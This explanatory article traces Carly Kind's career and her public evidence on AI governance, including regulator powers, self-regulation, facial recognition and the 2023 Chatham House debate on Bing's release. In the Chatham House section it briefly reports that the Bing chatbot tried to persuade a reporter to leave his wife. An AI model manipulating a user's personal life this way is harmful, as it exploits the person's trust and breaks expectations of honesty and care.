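# Carly Kind's speeches, interviews and parliamentary evidence on AI governance

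## Who Carly Kind is and what record exists of her public appearances

Carly Kind is an Australian human rights lawyer who works on the governance of data and artificial intelligence. From July 2019 to February 2024 she directed the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect people and how governments might regulate them. On 26 February 2024 she became Australia's Privacy Commissioner, the official who oversees how organisations covered by the country's Privacy Act handle personal information. As director she urged governments to equip regulators better, so her statements from before and after she became a regulator herself are worth comparing.

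### Career

Material from before her time at the Institute appears under her birth name, Carly Nyst, so a search for "Carly Kind" alone will miss it. In *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map*, a profile for the regulatory news service MLex, Cropp (2024) reports that she comes from Queensland's Gold Coast, where her father was a criminal defence lawyer. She took a law degree at the University of Queensland, and in her first job, with the activist lawyer Andrew Boe, she worked on the inquest into the death in custody of an Aboriginal man on Palm Island. She left for the United Nations in Switzerland partly because she found Australian law, which had no human rights act, too restrictive.

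Kind traces her interest in privacy to a grandfather who fought in the French resistance and to the growth of state surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She came to see privacy as a right on which others, including free expression, depend. She gives this account in the *Communications Law Bulletin interview with Commissioner Kind* (2024), republished by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), where she now serves. When she turns to AI, this background probably leads her to ask early on who holds power over whom and who can check it. She jokes to Cropp that she talks about power all the time.

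Her best-known early post was legal director of Privacy International, a London organisation that campaigns against unlawful surveillance. She ran its strategic litigation, court cases chosen for their chance of changing the law. According to Cropp, one of them, against the British intelligence services, eventually led to an overhaul of the UK's surveillance rules.

The dates of Kind's job at Privacy International are less certain than those of her later jobs. According to Cropp, she joined in 2014. The Green European Journal's introduction to an interview with her describes her as head of advocacy there until the end of 2015, while *Carly Nyst*, a speaker page from Integrity 20, lists her as legal director. Kind recalls almost five years of consulting between Privacy International and the Institute, which would mean she left in late 2014. Mark Dreyfus, then Australia's Attorney-General,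 dates the consulting from 2015 in *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*, and 2015 is the best-supported year for her departure.

As a consultant, she wrote data protection frameworks for UN agencies in West Africa and data ethics guidelines for telecoms companies, and spent almost two years on a European Commission project promoting privacy law in Asia and Latin America. The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* also lists advisory work for UNICEF and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. In 2018, before she ran the institute, she also advised the UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the UN, on a report about AI and freedom of expression.

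The same notice has her starting at the Institute on 15 July, and Dreyfus gives the year as 2019. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) announced that Bennett, a data scientist on its board, would cover Kind's maternity leave from May to December 2023. On 27 November, before that cover was due to end, the OAIC (2023) welcomed Kind's appointment in Australia. Bennett was still interim director when Kind left in February 2024, and in April the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) named Gaia Marcus, a former civil servant, as the permanent successor. Kind's leave explains a gap in the record in the second half of 2023, when AI regulation was a busy subject in British politics and someone else usually spoke for the Institute.

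The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* wrongly calls her Australia's first Privacy Commissioner. Angelene Falk had been doing the job alongside that of Information Commissioner. Kind's appointment in 2024 gave the post its own holder for the first time since 2015, beside an Information Commissioner and a Freedom of Information Commissioner. Her term is five years, and AFIA's *Carly Kind, Privacy Commissioner, OAIC*, an event programme from 2026, lists her as still in office. She told Cropp that she had spent years "on the side of asking for more regulation" and wanted to try making it happen.

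### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, set up the Institute in 2018 with £5 million over five years. Its founding partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science) and techUK (the technology industry's trade association). The Foundation funds the Institute and appoints its leaders. It chose Kind and, in 2020, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall as chair (University of Southampton, 2020).

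Both the Foundation and the university describe the Institute as a research and "deliberative" body. Alongside its studies, it runs public deliberation, which, like a citizens' jury, gives groups of ordinary people time and information to discuss a question and reach conclusions. Kind argued for this before the House of Lords Liaison Committee in October 2020, in a session published as *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020). She said that organisations had published about a hundred ethical codes for AI since 2017 and broadly agreed on the principles, but that a principle such as fairness has no single meaning. Her example was that summer's row over A-level results, in which an algorithm had set the grades of pupils who could not sit their exams. Technical skill cannot decide between several defensible definitions, so Kind concluded that the whole of society has to take part.

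Her second reason was that people in the Institute's deliberations had repeatedly said they would trust a technology only if someone outside the organisation using it kept watch. This finding supports much of what she says about regulation, so its limits matter. A citizens' jury can show what people conclude after hearing the arguments, but not how many people in the country hold that view, and the choice of briefing material and speakers may affect the result. The Institute was also citing its own exercises to support its own policy. Kind acknowledged some of these limits when she told MPs that much of what she knew about people's relationship with their data came from qualitative work of this kind, and that she did not think studies existed that went deep enough.

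### The UK regulators she discusses

Kind refers repeatedly to three British regulators in her evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in companies and public bodies, so it has a role in most uses of AI that involve personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices monopolies, mergers and unfair treatment of consumers, and in autumn 2020 it was recruiting specialists to examine companies' algorithms. Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecoms. When Kind gave evidence that autumn, it was also expected to start regulating harmful content on social media, and it has since been given that role.

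No regulator was responsible for AI as such, and the regulators' responsibilities overlapped. A social media company's algorithm, for example, may process personal data, strengthen a monopoly and spread harmful material at once. Simon McDougall, then deputy information commissioner, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that the three bodies had set up a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum because of this overlap. In Australia, Kind's office is the nearest counterpart to the ICO.

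### How oral evidence works

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of the House of Commons or House of Lords that examines a subject or a government department. It opens an inquiry, collects written submissions and invites witnesses to answer questions in public. Parliament webcasts the session and publishes a transcript with numbered questions.

Kind gave evidence to MPs on 13 October 2020. The transcript, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2020), lists eleven members and three witnesses: Kind, Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute and Jiahong Chen of the University of Nottingham. The chair, Julian Knight, asked members to declare their interests, put one opening question to all three witnesses and then followed up with Kind alone. Other members took turns after him. The questions are numbered 176 to 235 because the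 numbering continued from earlier sessions. The transcript bears the full committee's name, but the event page, UK Parliament's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2020), lists the session under a sub-committee on online harms and disinformation.

Some transcripts are first published uncorrected. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, puts a standard warning on these transcripts that neither members nor witnesses have had a chance to correct the record. The transcript of Kind's Lords session, held the day after her Commons session, is the corrected version.

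Parliamentary committees can put witnesses on oath but seldom do, and nobody checks an answer before the witness gives it. Time is also limited, and the peers had about 45 minutes for three witnesses. The evidence is still useful, partly because witnesses do not choose the questions. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, pressed Kind on whether people's behaviour, as opposed to their answers to pollsters, showed that they cared about their data. She disputed the premise, but conceded that she had no survey evidence on how people felt about cookie choices and could not point to particular research on how they used them. A prepared speech is unlikely to have included that admission. Witnesses also correct one another. In the Lords, Roger Taylor, who chaired the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, agreed with much of what Kind said about privacy and the public good, but told the peers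 that the trade-off between the two could never be reduced to zero.

A transcript is excellent evidence of what Kind thought on a given day, but it is much weaker evidence that she was right, and it does not show that she had any influence. Committees normally end an inquiry with a report, whose recommendations the government can reject. The Commons inquiry ran from 14 September 2020 to 23 July 2021, and UK Parliament's *Online harms and the ethics of data* lists two letters from the Information Commissioner among its publications but no report. The MPs may have used what they heard in other work, but that inquiry produced no recommendation that anyone could trace to her.

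### The record and its gaps

The two October 2020 transcripts are the fullest record of her views in the early years. The main document for the later part of her directorship is the transcript of an early 2023 debate at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. The shorter pieces vary in value. The New Statesman ran a question-and-answer interview that begins with how she starts her working day. Kind (2024) is the prepared text of a keynote for Privacy Awareness Week in Queensland and may differ from what she said. The podcast Technology and Security interviewed her as Commissioner; the recording has her own words, while the programme notes are the producers' summary. Cropp's profile quotes her at length, using passages he selected.

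| Date | Occasion | Form of the record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Appointment to the Institute | Written statement | Nuffield Foundation |
| 13 October 2020 | Evidence to MPs | Full transcript | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee |
| 14 October 2020 | Evidence to peers | Full transcript, corrected | House of Lords Liaison Committee |
| 2022 | Magazine interview | Questions and answers | New Statesman |
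| Early 2023 | Chatham House debate | Full transcript | Chatham House |
| 8 March 2024 | Interview as new Commissioner | Questions and answers | OAIC |
| 7 May 2024 | Queensland keynote | Prepared text | Kind |
| 2024 | Podcast interview | Audio | Technology and Security |
| 26 September 2024 | MLex interview | Journalist's profile with quotations | Cropp |

She spoke in public far more often than this. The Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *CGHR Practitioner Series* (2023) advertised an online talk by her at Cambridge on 8 March 2023, with a biography and joining details but no account of what she said. The conference pages of CogX and the ABI, the British insurers' association, give only her biography. These pages share much of their wording, so their agreement adds little evidence. The page of CPDP, a privacy conference, lists her at the Australian regulator in its heading but at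 the Ada Lovelace Institute in the text below.

Press reports help to locate a session but are a poor substitute for the transcript. Computer Weekly's *Public data should not be held by US tech giants* reports that Kind, when asked about using data for the public good, described "the situation" as a false dichotomy. In the transcript, she applies the phrase more narrowly, to the idea that a society must choose between individual privacy and the public good.

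### Who else spoke for the Institute

Other people also represented the Institute in Parliament, and their statements could easily be mistaken for Kind's. On 13 June 2023, Fran Bennett spoke as interim director at a meeting on the government's AI white paper. The Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) calls the contributions oral evidence, but the meeting was hosted by an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of MPs and peers with none of a select committee's powers. Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate* includes the Institute on the witness list for a session on a data protection bill on 10 May 2023. The list does not establish that Kind spoke, and Bennett was due to take over that month.

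The Institute's witnesses at later sessions are named. Gaia Marcus appeared for the Institute before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 14 October 2025, for its inquiry *Digital centre of Government* (2025). Michael Birtwistle, the Institute's associate director for law and policy, gave evidence two weeks later to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). By then Kind had been in Australia for well over a year.

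Written submissions are harder to separate from Kind's own statements, because the Institute often asked for what she, as its director, had asked for. Kind told MPs in 2020 that Ofcom would need powers to demand access to social media platforms' algorithms. In written evidence on the Online Safety Bill, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for clearer powers for Ofcom to inspect platforms and set out the kinds of evidence inspectors should be able to obtain, including company policies. Kind may well have agreed with all of it, but the submission is the Institute's text, and its extra detail cannot count as something she said.

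## Her evidence to MPs in October 2020 and other statements from 2019 to 2021

Julian Knight, the chair, opened the session of 13 October 2020 by asking about the CMA's new algorithm specialists. He asked whether regulators could do this kind of work and whether others should take it up. Kind's reply is her fullest account from these years of what it takes to regulate an automated system.

### What a regulator needs to inspect an algorithm

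Kind told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that technical skill is a large part of what a regulator needs, but not enough. She said a regulator also needs a legal framework that sets specific standards for systems to meet, rather than broad notions of ethics, and powers to demand access to a system and make the company disclose information. It also needs what she called an infrastructure, a working procedure for using the skills and powers together. She compared this procedure to audits in the financial sector and wanted it to include interviews as well as technical tests.

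She named Ofcom and social media as an example but did not develop it. Suppose Ofcom suspects that a platform's recommendation system steers teenagers who watch one video about dieting towards videos that promote eating disorders. Ofcom could set up test accounts, but these would show only what the system recommended to them. With a power of access, it could get the system itself, the record of what real fourteen-year-olds saw and the company's internal experiments. It would then need analysts who can read that material and a standard to judge it by, such as a rule that platforms must not recommend this content to under-18s. Without a standard, Ofcom could have evidence of the pattern but could not find the company in breach. Interviews matter too, because documents often leave out the reasons for a choice. An engineer might tell Ofcom that the team had tried a safer version and dropped it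 because people spent less time on the app.

Kind's list covers finding out what a system does. She did not mention penalties in that answer, but accountability also requires somebody to impose consequences.

Her later answers help explain why she wanted more than technical tests. John Nicolson, a Scottish National Party MP, brought up facial recognition software that had wrongly matched members of the US Congress to criminals. Kind called this the simplest kind of bias, an inaccuracy that comes from training. Her harder case was an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for further care. Its designers had trained it on insurance data on patients' spending. White patients had better insurance and spent more, so the system recommended more care for them than for black patients in equivalent cases. The data were accurate, but the designers had treated spending as a measure of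 need, a fault that an inspector looking only for errors would have missed.

She told Nicolson that a bias audit, which tests whether a system gives fair outcomes to different groups, was technically possible, but that whoever ran it would need access. At least 60 local authorities were using algorithms to flag families at risk of homelessness or children who might need care, and the public had no way of knowing which authorities they were. Some authorities might not be able to test for bias themselves because they had bought a black box from a private company. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute added that comparing outcomes between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which many digital services don't record.

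Kind also said that public bodies tend to use these systems on people who already face discrimination, such as benefit claimants and migrants. This use can itself be discriminatory even when outcomes are equal, because a system could treat every claimant alike and still monitor only claimants.

### Why she thought self-regulation had failed

Knight then told her that the government's forthcoming response on misinformation relied largely on self-regulation, and asked whether that was robust enough. Kind said it was quite clear that self-regulation "has failed", particularly in the case of platforms. Her argument runs roughly like this:

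1. The platforms are so large that they have little incentive to meet the standards the public would expect of them.
2. The data economy rewards them for using personal data to sell advertising, and does not reward putting the brakes on.
3. The harms are visible in disinformation, hate speech and discriminatory algorithms, including Uber and Lyft prices that disadvantaged communities of colour.
4. The public wants independent oversight, even at some cost to itself.

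Kind concluded that some external accountability mechanism was "absolutely imperative". She said that many of the companies meant well and had done a lot, which if anything strengthens her case, since more good intentions would then change little.

These premises don't all support the same conclusion, however. Uber and Lyft make their money mainly from fares, so advertising incentives cannot explain her pricing example. Persistent harm shows that self-regulation has not stopped it, but not that a regulator would do better. In her next answer, Kind conceded that nobody in the world had worked out how to regulate online technologies. Public demand is a democratic reason for oversight, not evidence that companies have failed. Her argument still supports the narrower claim that a company which writes its own rules can relax them when they become expensive. Kind made the same point when Kevin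 Brennan, a Labour MP, asked why she had no smart speaker. She said that companies like Amazon and Google had changed their terms before and she did not trust them not to do it again.

Kind said that a survey by Doteveryone, a think tank that campaigned for responsible technology, had found around 60% of people in favour of more regulation of online services even if it limited their choice. That is about right. Miller, Kitcher and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 2,000 people for Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* just before the first lockdown. Given two statements to choose from, 64% preferred heavier regulation, even if smaller services struggled to make money and there were fewer services to choose from, and 36% preferred lighter regulation. This forced choice left no room for people who were unsure, but a plainer question gave a similar result, with 58% saying the sector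 had too little regulation and 2% saying it had too much. Kind stretched the finding a little when she said people would also accept a limit on innovation, since the question mentioned only small companies and consumer choice.

Her other figure was wrong. She told MPs that black women were 27 times more likely to suffer online abuse than white women and men. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, a British campaign group, says that women are 27 times more likely than men to suffer online harassment, and that black women are 84% more likely than white women to receive abusive or problematic tweets. Kind seems to have merged the two statistics. The 84% figure is a much smaller difference than the one she gave, but it still supports her point that black women have more reason than most to want a regulator.

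### Keeping pace with the platforms

Knight objected that a regulatory framework could hardly keep up with the technology, partly because anyone who goes to work for a regulator soon falls out of touch. Kind added that the platforms had a monopoly on excellent computer scientists and that regulators could not match the salaries at Google or Facebook.

Her answer was to rely on processes instead of hard and fast rules. She listed impact assessments, risk assessments, audits, inspections and ways for people to get redress. A duty to assess the risks of whatever a company builds next should last longer than a rule about one feature, which may be out of date after the next software update.

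This deals with rules going out of date, but not with who will do the work. Processes may well need more expert staff than fixed rules do, because somebody has to judge whether a company's risk assessment is honest and its precautions adequate. The company does some of the work by writing the assessment, and people who seek redress alert the regulator to problems. Tennison suggested that outside organisations could act as mystery shoppers, for instance by applying to an insurance service once as Mohammed and once as John. But the regulator still has to make the final judgement, and the company's engineers will still know the system better. Kind did not propose higher pay, secondments or a levy on the platforms, any of which would have come closer to answering Knight's question.

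This answer is also somewhat at odds with her opening one, in which she asked for specific thresholds. The two are compatible if the law sets an outcome, such as a limit on how much more often a system may wrongly flag one ethnic group than another, and lets companies decide how to achieve it. She did not explain this to the MPs.

### Data rights that few people use

Kind also gave a shortage of staff as one of two reasons why data rights do so little. The GDPR, the European data protection law that then applied in the UK, gives people rights to have their data deleted and to move it between platforms. Kind said that most people don't know about these rights, don't know how to use them, or give up because enforcing them means going to the ICO or finding a lawyer. She also said that the ICO had become "the regulator for everything, because data are everything", and lacked the staff to deal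 with tens of thousands of small violations a day.

She gave no source for the tens of thousands, but the mechanism is plausible. A right that people enforce by complaining does little to protect them if nobody can act on the complaint, and people who expect nothing to happen stop complaining. Miller and colleagues found that 26% of people had reported a problem online and nothing had come of it. They asked about reporting in general, not about the ICO, so the finding supports her claim only loosely.

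Kind did not accept that practical difficulty was a reason to leave a right out of the law. Damian Hinds asked whether it was realistic to let young adults erase their childhood from the internet. She replied that data brokers, which combine information about individuals from many sources, claimed to track up to 5 billion consumers. If a company can link a person's data across the web to sell it, somebody can at least try to use such links to delete it.

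### How Tennison and Chen differed from her

Neither of the other witnesses defended self-regulation, and both doubted that individual consent gave people much protection. Tennison cared most about how organisations use data and what happens as a result. She said that even with access to an algorithm, you cannot always tell what it will do in practice, so someone has to monitor its results. That is a useful caution about the access powers Kind wanted. Tennison also argued against relying on consent because, if enough people like her share their data, companies can infer things about her even after she has refused. She saw promise in "data institutions", organisations that look after data on behalf of a community.

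Jiahong Chen, the researcher from Nottingham, wanted earlier action. He argued that organisations should assess the impact of an important system and consult the public before using it, and that heavy reliance on consent shifts the burden of compliance onto users. He also talked more about competition, and mentioned proposals for a single digital regulator without endorsing them. When Brennan suggested a digital bill of rights, Chen said the priority was to enforce existing law, and Kind broadly agreed. She herself emphasised what a regulator can compel a company to hand over and explain.

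### Facial recognition and the voluntary pause

*Biometrics and facial recognition technology* (Kind, 2019) proposed a voluntary moratorium on new uses of facial recognition by public bodies and companies. Kind published the post on 2 July 2019, about two weeks before she formally became director. She cited as a precedent the British insurance industry's agreement in 2001 to a moratorium on the use of genetic testing. She argued that a pause was a middle way between doing nothing and a ban, and would leave time to gather evidence and build public trust.

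In September 2019 the Institute published a YouGov survey of 4,109 adults, and Kind said that the UK "is not ready for facial recognition technology". The figures in the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* are strong evidence of public support for limits and weaker evidence of support for a halt. Of those surveyed, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use, and 49% supported everyday police use with safeguards. Half backed a voluntary pause in sales to the police, and 70% backed one for schools. Among people from ethnic minorities, 56% wanted a right to opt out, compared with 46% overall, but only 236 of them took part.

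The survey came out on the day the High Court upheld South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. Kind responded in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) that the technology might be lawful without its use being ethical. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the police's use unlawful, so the existing law was stricter than the first ruling had suggested.

A voluntary pause is a form of self-regulation, since each company decides whether to join and when to stop. In 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, Microsoft held back sales to US police until there was a federal law, and Amazon barred police use for a year. Kind counted the moves by Amazon and IBM as progress. That August she was still praising voluntary restraint, but in October she told MPs that self-regulation had failed. These views are consistent if the pause was only a stopgap, and in 2019 she had called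 it "a first step". Still, Amazon could decline to renew its one-year ban, which illustrates the weakness she described to MPs.

### Pandemic technology

In February 2020, Kind predicted in *Nowhere to hide* (2020) that AI governance would be the year's most important policy debate, with facial recognition the application causing most concern. By the spring she was working on contact-tracing apps instead. She took part in an expert group at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which led to a report for Canada's Chief Science Advisor on 30 April, and in June she discussed the apps on The Logic's *Big Tech podcast* (2020).

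Kind concluded from the pandemic that "there is no such thing as beta testing on the public". She said this to MPs after Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour MP, described women who had received unwanted messages from people misusing their test and trace details. She argued that a few such stories destroy trust and lead people to avoid a system that would have helped them, so a government has to get the safeguards right before launch. In this case, an app that let people scan a code at the door would have avoided the need to hand over a phone number.

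She was less consistent about who should impose the safeguards. Apple and Google had built a system that let phones record contacts without sending them to a central database, and had declined to support apps that worked otherwise. In August 2020 Kind wrote that this had stopped dozens of governments from launching invasive apps, and counted it among the developments that helped correct imbalances of power. But Emily Taylor, a researcher on the same panel as Kind in Chatham House's *COVID-19, Trends in Technology*, said that the original British design had been fairly respectful of privacy, and that two unelected companies with over 99% of the market for mobile operating systems had forced their own policy on elected governments. The case is awkward for Kind, given how much she worries about unaccountable power, because the outcome may have been good for privacy but nobody outside the companies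 could have compelled them to choose it.

On that panel, held in spring 2021, she said a government considering vaccine passports should first decide whether it wants a system of permissions based on vaccination at all. It should ask whether the vaccines reduced transmission enough to justify one, and whether it was fair while many people could not yet get a vaccine. Young people, who were last in the queue, might end up staffing venues they were not allowed to visit, she said. The government should then consider privacy, and after that the app, which would need a paper version for the 10 to 20% of people whom digital services exclude. She doubted that an international system would be ready in time for the Covid-19 pandemic. That was too pessimistic, at least for Europe, where the European Union's certificate came into use in July 2021.

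### What she meant by AI ethics

In August 2020 VentureBeat published Kind's article *The term ethical AI is finally starting to mean something*, a short history of AI ethics. In her account, philosophers led a first wave, which produced 74 sets of principles between 2016 and 2019 and was open to the charge of "ethics washing", where companies use talk of ethics to put off regulation. Computer scientists led a second wave, which tried to fix bias by technical means. Kind thought this had narrowed the debate to whether a system works, when people should also ask whether anyone ought to build it. She welcomed a third wave, which was concerned with power and justice and used court cases, protests and audits. She also criticised the advisory board for Britain's first contact-tracing app as too weak to oversee anything.

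Four months later, in VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020), she took part of this back, calling her August view overly simplistic at best and naive at worst. By her account, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had criticised the harms of large language models. Kind now thought she had been unfair to researchers inside companies, because she had seen how they were co-opted but not how they resisted. She also cited a survey of 24 ethics practitioners, some of whom said their employers judged them on productivity and revenue. The survey was small, but Gebru's case suggested that even a well-known researcher had little protection.

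She still held that ethics cannot replace law. She described it as a "placeholder" for regulation or a complement to it, useful where a technology is too new for existing rules. Two months earlier she had similarly told MPs that a culture of ethics matters because legislation lags behind. In the December article she went further, arguing that as long as a few companies control the data, they have little commercial reason to tolerate internal critics. She therefore expected regulation and competition reform to be the most important instruments of ethical AI in 2021. As interim measures, she called for whistleblower protection, better-trained regulators, audits and inspections. She discussed ethical codes again at Chatham House in 2023.

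### UK regulators since 2020

Parliament has since created many of the powers she described. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require platforms to provide information and run tests, and it can interview their staff, audit them and fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA new powers over the largest technology companies, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for the ICO to require people to attend interviews.

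Other parts of her list are still missing in many places where organisations use AI. On 29 October 2025 Michael Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". He said that no regulator covered its use in recruitment, or in much of the benefits and tax system, and that education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools. He added that the 2025 Act had made it easier to make automated decisions about people without their consent. Birtwistle spoke for the institute Kind used to run, so his agreement with her is unsurprising, but Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, also said that regulators lacked the skills they would need.

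Ravi Naik, a solicitor who had appeared before the same committee in July, made the same point Kind had made in 2020, that regulators may have the power to investigate a system but lack the skills to examine it. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* also reports his estimate that taking a private company to court just to uphold one's rights costs a seven-figure sum.

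## The Chatham House debate of early 2023 and other appearances in 2022 and 2023

In a New Statesman interview, probably from June 2022, Kind called for an Act of Parliament on biometric data, such as the facial measurements that let software recognise a person. The Act would cover companies as well as public bodies. Three years earlier she had proposed only a voluntary pause on facial recognition. On 29 June the Ada Lovelace Institute published its own case for such a law, along with a legal review it had commissioned in 2020, according to its *The Ryder Review and the future of biometrics governance*.

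She praised the UK's algorithmic transparency standard, a common format for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, and hoped the government would later make publication mandatory. That would have addressed her complaint to MPs in 2020 that nobody could find out which councils were using algorithms on families.

She liked the government's plans for deregulation after Brexit much less. As a human rights lawyer, she was particularly worried by the plan to replace the Human Rights Act with a British Bill of Rights, because judges had spent decades working out how one right limits another. She called the European Union's regulation of data and technology the gold standard, and suggested that the UK draw on the EU's draft AI Act, which covered all sectors, for its own framework. The UK has not done so. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the Institute, writes in *Great (public)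 expectations* (2025) that the government had still not proposed an AI bill 18 months after taking office, and that the EU was moving to weaken some of its own rules. Parker regrets both developments.

None of this concerned chatbots. Kind's review of the year, *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022* (2022), does not mention them, although she published it three weeks after ChatGPT came out. According to Real World Data Science's *AI and digital ethics in 2023* (2023), her colleague Andrew Strait was already worried in December 2022 about ChatGPT's release straight to the public. Kind made that worry the centre of her argument at Chatham House.

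### The panel

The debate almost certainly took place on 27 February 2023. Sidley Austin's *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists a Chatham House discussion on that day, held in partnership with Microsoft and the law firm. The title differs from the one on the transcript, Chatham House's *Who Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, but the subject fits, one panellist came from Microsoft, and a Sidley lawyer asked a question from the floor. The date also fits the speakers' description of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a few weeks old, since Microsoft had released it on 7 February, according to Dazed.

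Julie Brill, Microsoft's chief privacy officer and a former US Federal Trade Commissioner, spoke first, followed by Stephen Almond, who was responsible for technology and innovation at the ICO, and then Kind. Microsoft had helped to put on this debate about its own product, and Kind was its main critic on the panel. The moderator, John Thornhill of the Financial Times, disclosed that he sat on the Institute's board. He pressed Brill hardest, but he also told Kind that she had covered only the risks and asked her for some benefits.

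### Who decides when research becomes deployment

Brill opened by saying that large language models could draft reports, summarise meetings, write code and suggest diagnoses. She compared them to an assistant in the first or second year of college, whose work you would need to check. Kind said this sounded like a tool in a research lab that did impressive things but was often wrong, used a lot of energy and needed more work, yet the public already had it.

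She called this a "permanent beta mode". A beta version is unfinished software that a developer gives to users, normally for a limited time, so that they can find the faults. She said OpenAI and others justified releasing their products this way by saying they needed the feedback, which in her view amounted to experimenting on people. She asked when regulators and the public got a say. In 2020 she had told MPs that governments could not beta test on the public, and she now applied the same idea to companies.

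Kind was more concerned about how chatbots would affect people looking for information than about this chatbot's particular failings. In a two-hour conversation that was already famous, it had tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, to leave his wife. A company can fix a fault like that without changing how it releases its next product. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise Wikipedia, instead of reading it, depends on one more intermediary, and Kind thought the internet's earlier intermediaries had given rise to much of its disinformation and abuse.

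Brill replied that Microsoft had not launched Bing "into the wild". She said it had given the chatbot to a very limited number of outside technologists and reporters to challenge it. This understates the release, since Microsoft had said a few days earlier that more than a million people in 169 countries had access. Her better point was that outsiders find things that insiders miss. Microsoft had prepared for misinformation and racial bias, but not for a reporter who would ask the chatbot about its "shadow self". Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges per session, according to its notice quoted in *AI Roundup 003* (2023), though Brill put the limit at about six.

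That is a good reason to test a product with outsiders, but it does not justify the company deciding alone how many people take part, how much harm is acceptable and when to stop. Brill compared the launch to the final phase of testing a medicine, when it is already on sale and the maker watches for side effects. But a medicine reaches that phase only after a regulator has seen the earlier trials and approved it. Nobody outside Microsoft had approved Bing, so the comparison supports Kind's argument more than Brill's.

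However, Kind did not say who should make the decision or what a developer would have to prove. A licence, a compulsory independent test and a staged release that a regulator could halt would each have met her objection, at very different costs. She said the panel should return to the question but never offered a proposal.

### Company governance and existing law

Thornhill asked Brill why technology companies alone should settle these matters. She said Microsoft had long called for regulation, and that until governments acted, the company had to govern itself. She described impact assessments, public notes on how a system works, an Office of Responsible AI that oversees the engineers, and executives who answer to the board. Microsoft had also published its internal standard and invited comments.

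All the bodies in that chain are part of Microsoft. Outsiders could comment on the standard but could not enforce it or stop the company from loosening it, so the arrangement falls short of accountability. Kind conceded that Microsoft was one of the best companies at regulating itself, much as she had told MPs in 2020 that many companies meant well.

Almond was more sceptical that the law had gaps. He argued that much of the existing law already applies to AI, because regulators mostly regulate the uses of a technology. Data protection law, for instance, requires organisations to process personal data fairly and not to collect too much of it, whatever software they use. The ICO had fined Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting people's photographs from the web to build a facial recognition database. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had made the company formerly called WeightWatchers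 destroy algorithms it had developed with children's health data, a heavy penalty because the company lost what it had built as well as the data.

Both examples concern personal data, and in both the regulator acted after the event. The ICO would have much less scope to act on a chatbot that summarises published medical research badly, because that might not involve personal data. The Clearview case was also an uncertain precedent. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal ruled two years later that it did.

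Almond accepted later in the evening that data protection would not be enough in every case. He said that in medicine, law and finance, a regulator might want to scrutinise a system before anyone uses it. This was close to what Kind was asking for.

### What a chatbot changes in a doctor's surgery

In Brill's most striking example, a doctor working with Microsoft had typed in the symptoms of a disease that he believed 99.5% of doctors would misdiagnose, and the model had given what he thought was the right answer. A single case that the doctor picked himself is weak evidence of how often the model is right. Kind did not raise this problem, but asked what happens to medicine if doctors come to rely on such answers.

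Suppose a GP starts asking a chatbot to summarise the latest research on a drug. The summaries are good, so after some months she stops reading the papers. One day a summary leaves out a trial that found a serious side effect in older patients. She has no reason to notice, and her colleagues, who might once have read the trial, use the same chatbot. Medical schools may also decide that students no longer need to learn how to judge a trial. Fewer doctors would then catch the chatbot's mistakes, even though it is no worse than when she started using it.

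Kind asked similar questions about peer review, radiologists who work with image recognition, and what medical students should now study. She said it was not fair to expect a company to answer them. A company can test its model, but it does not set the curriculum or decide how long an appointment lasts. An online questioner gave another example, of patients who may arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis and ask for treatment that the health service cannot provide.

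Brill answered that doctors already use summaries of research and remain responsible for the diagnosis. That makes clear who is to blame for a mistake, but the GP still has no way of knowing what the summary left out. Thornhill had already raised people's tendency to trust whatever a computer says, which makes the doctor's check even less reliable. Kind went too far when she said that a new tool changes a complex system "fundamentally". She referred to studies of similar systems but named none, and many tools change very little. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that the supplier cannot see or cannot control some important effects.

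Opinion in British medicine has since moved towards her view. Parker cites research by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, in which a large majority of GPs saw a lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. On 10 September 2026, UnHerd (2026) reported that the UK's medicines regulator had called for better regulation of the AI products that doctors use to take notes and analyse scans.

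### Ethical codes and political choices

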